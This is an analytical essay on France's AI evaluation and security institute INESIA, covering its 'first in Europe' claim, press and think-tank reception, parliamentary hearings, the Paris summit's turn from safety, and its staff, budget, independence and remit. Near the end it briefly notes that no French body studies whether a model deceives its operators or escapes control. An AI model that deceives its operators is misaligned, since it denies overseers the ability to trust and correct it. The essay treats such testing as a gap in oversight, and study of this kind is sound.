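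The report is solid and rather sober, and Strubel presented it as an alternative to the "merchants of fear" and the "merchants of dreams". It is doubtful how much credit INESIA deserves for it. ANSSI described the report as the result of several months' work, which must have begun before the launch. Twelve days after the announcement, Inria was using the new name for joint work, but ANSSI's press release named Inria, LNE and PEReN individually and did not mention INESIA.

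### "Une première en Europe"

In his preface to the press kit, Bayrou called the creation of INESIA "une première en Europe" (a first in Europe). Later in the kit, the government called INESIA the first European institute for the evaluation and security of AI, but directly below that claim it listed the United Kingdom among the members of the network that INESIA would allow France to join. It listed the members twice, once with the United States and once without, presumably because an editor forgot to delete one version.

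The claim that INESIA was the first in Europe is wrong as it stands, because the British institute had opened in November 2023. The government said that INESIA's combination of risk analysis, model evaluation and support for national regulators gave France a distinctive position. It might defend the claim by arguing that this combination was new, but having a distinctive position is different from being first.

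Bayrou's claim is easier to defend if he meant the European Union, as French politicians often do when they say "Europe". Germany and Italy took part in the network only through the EU, which was represented there by the AI Office, a regulator for the whole bloc. Among the network's members, INESIA was the first national institute from an EU country.

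## How was INESIA received, and what did later events show?

INESIA drew little independent comment in its first two months. Most articles about it repeated the government's announcement, and the think tanks that criticised France that February directed their criticism at the summit. Christelle D'Intorni, a member of parliament, raised the most pointed question in March 2025 when she asked what resources the institute would have. By December 2026 INESIA had a work programme and its first publications, but its staff numbers and overall budget were apparently still not public.

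### First reactions

The press mostly reported the launch in the government's own terms. Indiplomacy presented it as "a major step" towards secure and responsible AI and quoted Chappaz. ActuIA, a French trade publication, wrote on its security page that France had taken "significant steps". Neither judgement is strong evidence of outside approval.

At the end of March, De Giovanni (2025) wrote in *The AI Race*, a note for the law firm Rimon, that France had "fulfilled its commitments made at the Seoul Summit" by opening the institute and co-chairing the Paris summit. That is too generous, since the Seoul texts did not commit any country to founding an institute. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* noted that France was the first EU member state to join the international network. This is a more careful version of Bayrou's "first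 in Europe", but it is not an assessment of INESIA, which did not exist when France joined.

It is hard to find any public comment on INESIA from those two months by university researchers or by CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety. One might have expected CeSIA to comment, since a programme to coordinate four French public bodies was close to its interests. Some time before the launch, CeSIA's founders wrote in *Announcing CeSIA* that AI safety was at its root a coordination problem and that they would start with what they could achieve in France and Europe. The specialists who explained INESIA in public, such as Fabien Le Voyer, worked for its members.

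Two think tanks published commentaries on the summit that did not mention INESIA. *France's AI Action Summit*, by Laura Caroli for CSIS, discussed the renaming of the British institute, rumours that the American one would follow, and a new Chinese body that was China's answer to calls for a safety institute. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for the British defence think tank RUSI, listed the British institute among its reasons for hope. The omission of INESIA is odd, since France hosted the summit. Both pieces were short and had a lot to cover, but the omission suggests that INESIA had made little impression abroad.

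The most likely reason for the silence is that there was little to assess. The government had given no budget, staff number or test results, and within a week journalists had bigger news to cover from the summit.

### The hearings in Parliament

Stéphane Bouillon, then head of the SGDSN, spoke about INESIA to the defence committee on 19 February 2025, at a hearing on updating France's national strategic review. Geneviève Darrieussecq, a centrist deputy, had asked how the update would deal with AI. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2025), Bouillon replied that the existing review mentioned AI only twice, and that the state had since set up new arrangements, notably INESIA, which his office ran with the DGE. He said its members were there to think about the investment and the security measures that uses of AI require. This sounds more like a coordinating committee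 than a test laboratory, although he gave INESIA only two sentences and may not have chosen his words very carefully.

On 18 March, D'Intorni, of the right-wing UDR group, asked Chappaz in the foreign affairs committee whether France risked settling for "a small observatory" that could not stand up to the information warfare of the great powers (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025). Information warfare was not the best example, because Viginum is the service that deals with it. She had also just warned that AI must not become a pretext for uncontrolled public spending, which fits poorly with a complaint that the institute might be too small.

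Asked about resources, Chappaz first addressed computing power, citing the €109 billion of private investment in data centres that France had announced at the summit. She said the government had taken a pragmatic approach to INESIA, pooling the strengths of existing institutes instead of creating and paying for an additional structure. She said those institutes could assess models' transparency, compliance with the AI Act, and security, including matters of state security. They could also help commercial evaluators judge how well models perform, she said. She gave no figures for INESIA's staff or funding.

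Eight days later, Chappaz appeared before the defence committee for a hearing on cybersecurity and AI. She described the work of ANSSI, Viginum and the defence ministry's AI agency at some length, but neither she nor any deputy mentioned INESIA, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 55* (2025). The hearing was the obvious place to bring up the institute if the government considered it an important part of national security at that point.

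### The summit's turn from safety to investment

Caroli described the Paris summit as a marked break with the previous two. Britain had limited its summit to 100 people from 30 countries, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries and focused on innovation, investment, culture and the environment. She found that AI safety had largely disappeared from the official documents, though researchers discussed it a lot at side events. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign the final declaration. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

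Campos and Touzet were harsher, and called the summit a setback for managing AI risk worldwide. They complained that the organisers had sidelined the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report. The organisers had also scheduled no follow-up to the promises companies had made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. Caroli added that many of the companies had kept those promises, but that none of them presented its framework at the event.

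None of these critics drew a conclusion about INESIA, but their criticism suggests that a government that plays down severe risks at its own summit may not want its institute to look for them. Companies that notice this have less reason to hand over their models for testing.

Chappaz replied for the government at the hearing of 18 March, saying that the summit had put security at the heart of the discussion even though it was not called a "safety summit" like its predecessors. This is hard to accept given her opening statement an hour or so earlier, in which she listed the summit's results as a declaration on ethical AI, a foundation with €400 million, a coalition for sustainable AI and the investments in data centres. INESIA came up only when D'Intorni asked about it.

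The summit probably drew some attention away from INESIA in February 2025, but it lasted only two days, and there is no sign that it stopped the institute's work. In early 2026 the SGDSN told the defence committee that INESIA had its first roadmap, according to the Assemblée nationale. On 7 December 2026, *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), an article on the French financial news site Boursorama, reported that INESIA had released its first publications that day. The article presented this as an attempt by France to gain influence in AI security, since it was far behind the United States and China in building models. Milo Rignell had recommended much the same strategy for Europe in 2023.

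### Staff, money and access

D'Intorni's question about resources is the most important doubt about INESIA, because the others matter little if the institute cannot do the tests. Testing the most advanced models requires people who can design the tests and interpret the results, a lot of computing power, and usually more access to the model than an ordinary customer has. Testing for some national security risks also requires staff with security clearance. INESIA has to rely on its members for all of this.

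The members do have some of it. According to SCAI's *Agnes DELABORDE* (2025), a profile on a Singaporean government site, the head of LNE's AI evaluation department was managing fifteen engineers and PhDs in April 2025, plus doctoral students and trainees. That is at least half the staff of a typical safety institute. Chappaz also told the foreign affairs committee that the Jean Zay supercomputer was there for France's research institutes to use. If Inria's researchers can get time on it, they can test any publicly downloadable model without asking its developer for permission. To test models that companies keep on their own servers, INESIA depends on the companies' goodwill, as the British institute did at its launch.

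But LNE's team had other work, including cybersecurity and tests for paying clients. Three months after INESIA's launch, the team was also no bigger than the fifteen or so people Rignell had counted in January 2024. It was too early to expect much recruitment, but the figure shows that INESIA did not begin with a new group of testers at LNE.

ANSSI was under even more pressure. Chappaz told the defence committee, in praise of the agency's efficiency, that a new European directive would raise the number of organisations under French cybersecurity rules from 500 to 15,000, and that ANSSI had a third of the staff of its German counterpart. In its report on its work in 2025, ANSSI (2026) warned that France had to prepare for much larger cyberattacks. An agency in that position will struggle to lend its best people to a joint programme for long.

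The government could staff an AI body quickly when it wanted to. Chappaz said in March 2025 that the defence ministry's AI agency had 130 experts and would have 250 by the end of the year, and Catherine Hervieu, a Green deputy, put its budget at €300 million a year. The agency builds AI systems for the armed forces, which is a much bigger job than evaluation, so INESIA needed far less money and far fewer staff. But thirty posts of its own would have cost only a small fraction of the agency's budget.

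Chappaz's argument about cost is therefore not very convincing. A stronger argument would have been that France's evaluation specialists already worked for the four members, so a new institute would have had to hire many of them away and would have started more slowly.

Inria's research programme of autumn 2026 is the best evidence of new money. LaLIST described the €13.5 million programme as a scientific roadmap for the "evaluation and security" of AI. INESIA's name contains the same two words, which makes a link between the programme and the institute a little more likely. The sum is close to the €15 million that the French Artificial Intelligence Commission had wanted for evaluation over five years. Even if Inria spent it all in two years, that would be less than €7 million a year, which on its own would not match a typical institute's budget. The money is also for research, which can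 produce excellent methods that nobody uses to test new models shortly before their release.

INESIA has moved slowly. Its first publications came a little over 22 months after its launch, whereas the American institute had joint test results to discuss within its first year. The comparison is slightly unfair because INESIA's members had published work together under their own names. But D'Intorni was right to ask about resources, and her fear that INESIA would be merely an observatory was reasonable for at least the first year. The roadmap and the publications are evidence against this, but INESIA would have to test the most advanced models regularly to rule it out.

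### Independence from the government

Institut Montaigne had wanted an independent authority because it thought governments had a motive to play down AI's risks. By that standard INESIA does badly, since both of its steering bodies are part of the executive. I think the DGE is a more serious problem than the SGDSN, even though so much of the SGDSN's work is secret.

The DGE belongs to the economy ministry, whose job includes helping French AI companies succeed. At the hearing of 18 March, Chappaz called Mistral AI and Hugging Face champions with a worldwide reputation, defended Mistral's partnership with Microsoft, and promised to apply the AI Act in a way that favoured innovation. Such statements are normal for a minister in her position, but if INESIA found that a Mistral model was unusually easy to misuse, her ministry would have a reason to want the result kept private. The SGDSN has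 much less at stake in Mistral's sales.

There is also a good argument for having a security body in charge. As British ministers said in 2023, some tests require very sensitive knowledge that an independent authority would have trouble getting. A security agency can also work openly, as ANSSI did when it presented its cyber-risk paper at a public scientific event. LNE and Inria have their own management, which gives their researchers some protection from the two steering bodies, though not from the ministries that fund them.

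Since the launch, the SGDSN seems to have become the more visible of the two. Minutes of the Assemblée nationale show that in 2026 it listed INESIA's roadmap for the foreign affairs committee alongside the national strategies for space, cybersecurity and foreign manipulation of information. It said it had taken care to involve Parliament each time, but its main examples were the strategic review and the strategy on manipulation. Boursorama illustrated its report on the first publications with a photograph of Nicolas Roche, Bouillon's successor at the SGDSN. This is consistent with a security-led institute, but it is not evidence that anyone has interfered with a result.

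The national digital and AI authority that France announced in April 2026 could reduce INESIA's dependence on the executive. If the authority is legally independent and can commission tests from INESIA's members, somebody outside the government would decide what to test and publish, which would meet part of Institut Montaigne's objection. INESIA will remain as dependent as before if the authority only supervises companies under the AI Act.

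### The breadth of the remit

While the British institute was narrowing its focus, INESIA took on everything from national security to the accuracy of medical software. Nobody seems to have criticised this publicly at the time, but a broader remit leaves fewer people for each subject. If LNE has fifteen people, for example, and several spend a year on test protocols for hospital scanners, they are not studying whether a new model can help someone attack a power station.

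One reply is that the two kinds of work share many methods. In both, testers have to choose representative questions, check that the model has not already seen the answers, and measure how much rewording the questions changes the score. LNE has dealt with such problems for years. Work for regulators also gives INESIA a reason to exist when ministers lose interest in severe risks.

This reply is convincing for cyberattacks, which ANSSI would want to study anyway. It is much weaker for loss of control, a danger that the British institute had in its programme from the beginning. No French regulator is likely to ask for tests of whether a model deceives its operators, and none of INESIA's four members had this as its main subject. Neither Bouillon nor Chappaz mentioned it when describing the institute to Parliament.

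Six weeks after the launch, Chappaz widened INESIA's remit. Laetitia Saint-Paul, a vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee, asked how the state could keep up with terrorists and organised criminals who use AI. The minister replied that France needed the skills to verify, authenticate and analyse such material, and that Viginum and INESIA were both working on this. None of LNE, Inria or the government had listed this work among INESIA's missions in February.

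By the end of 2026, the public emphasis was on security, at least in Boursorama's account of the first publications, while Inria's research programme covered both security and reliability. The wide remit has therefore not displaced security. The severe risks that worried the British in 2023 are a narrower subject, and readers can check INESIA's publications for whether its members have tested any of the most advanced models for those risks, and with what access.
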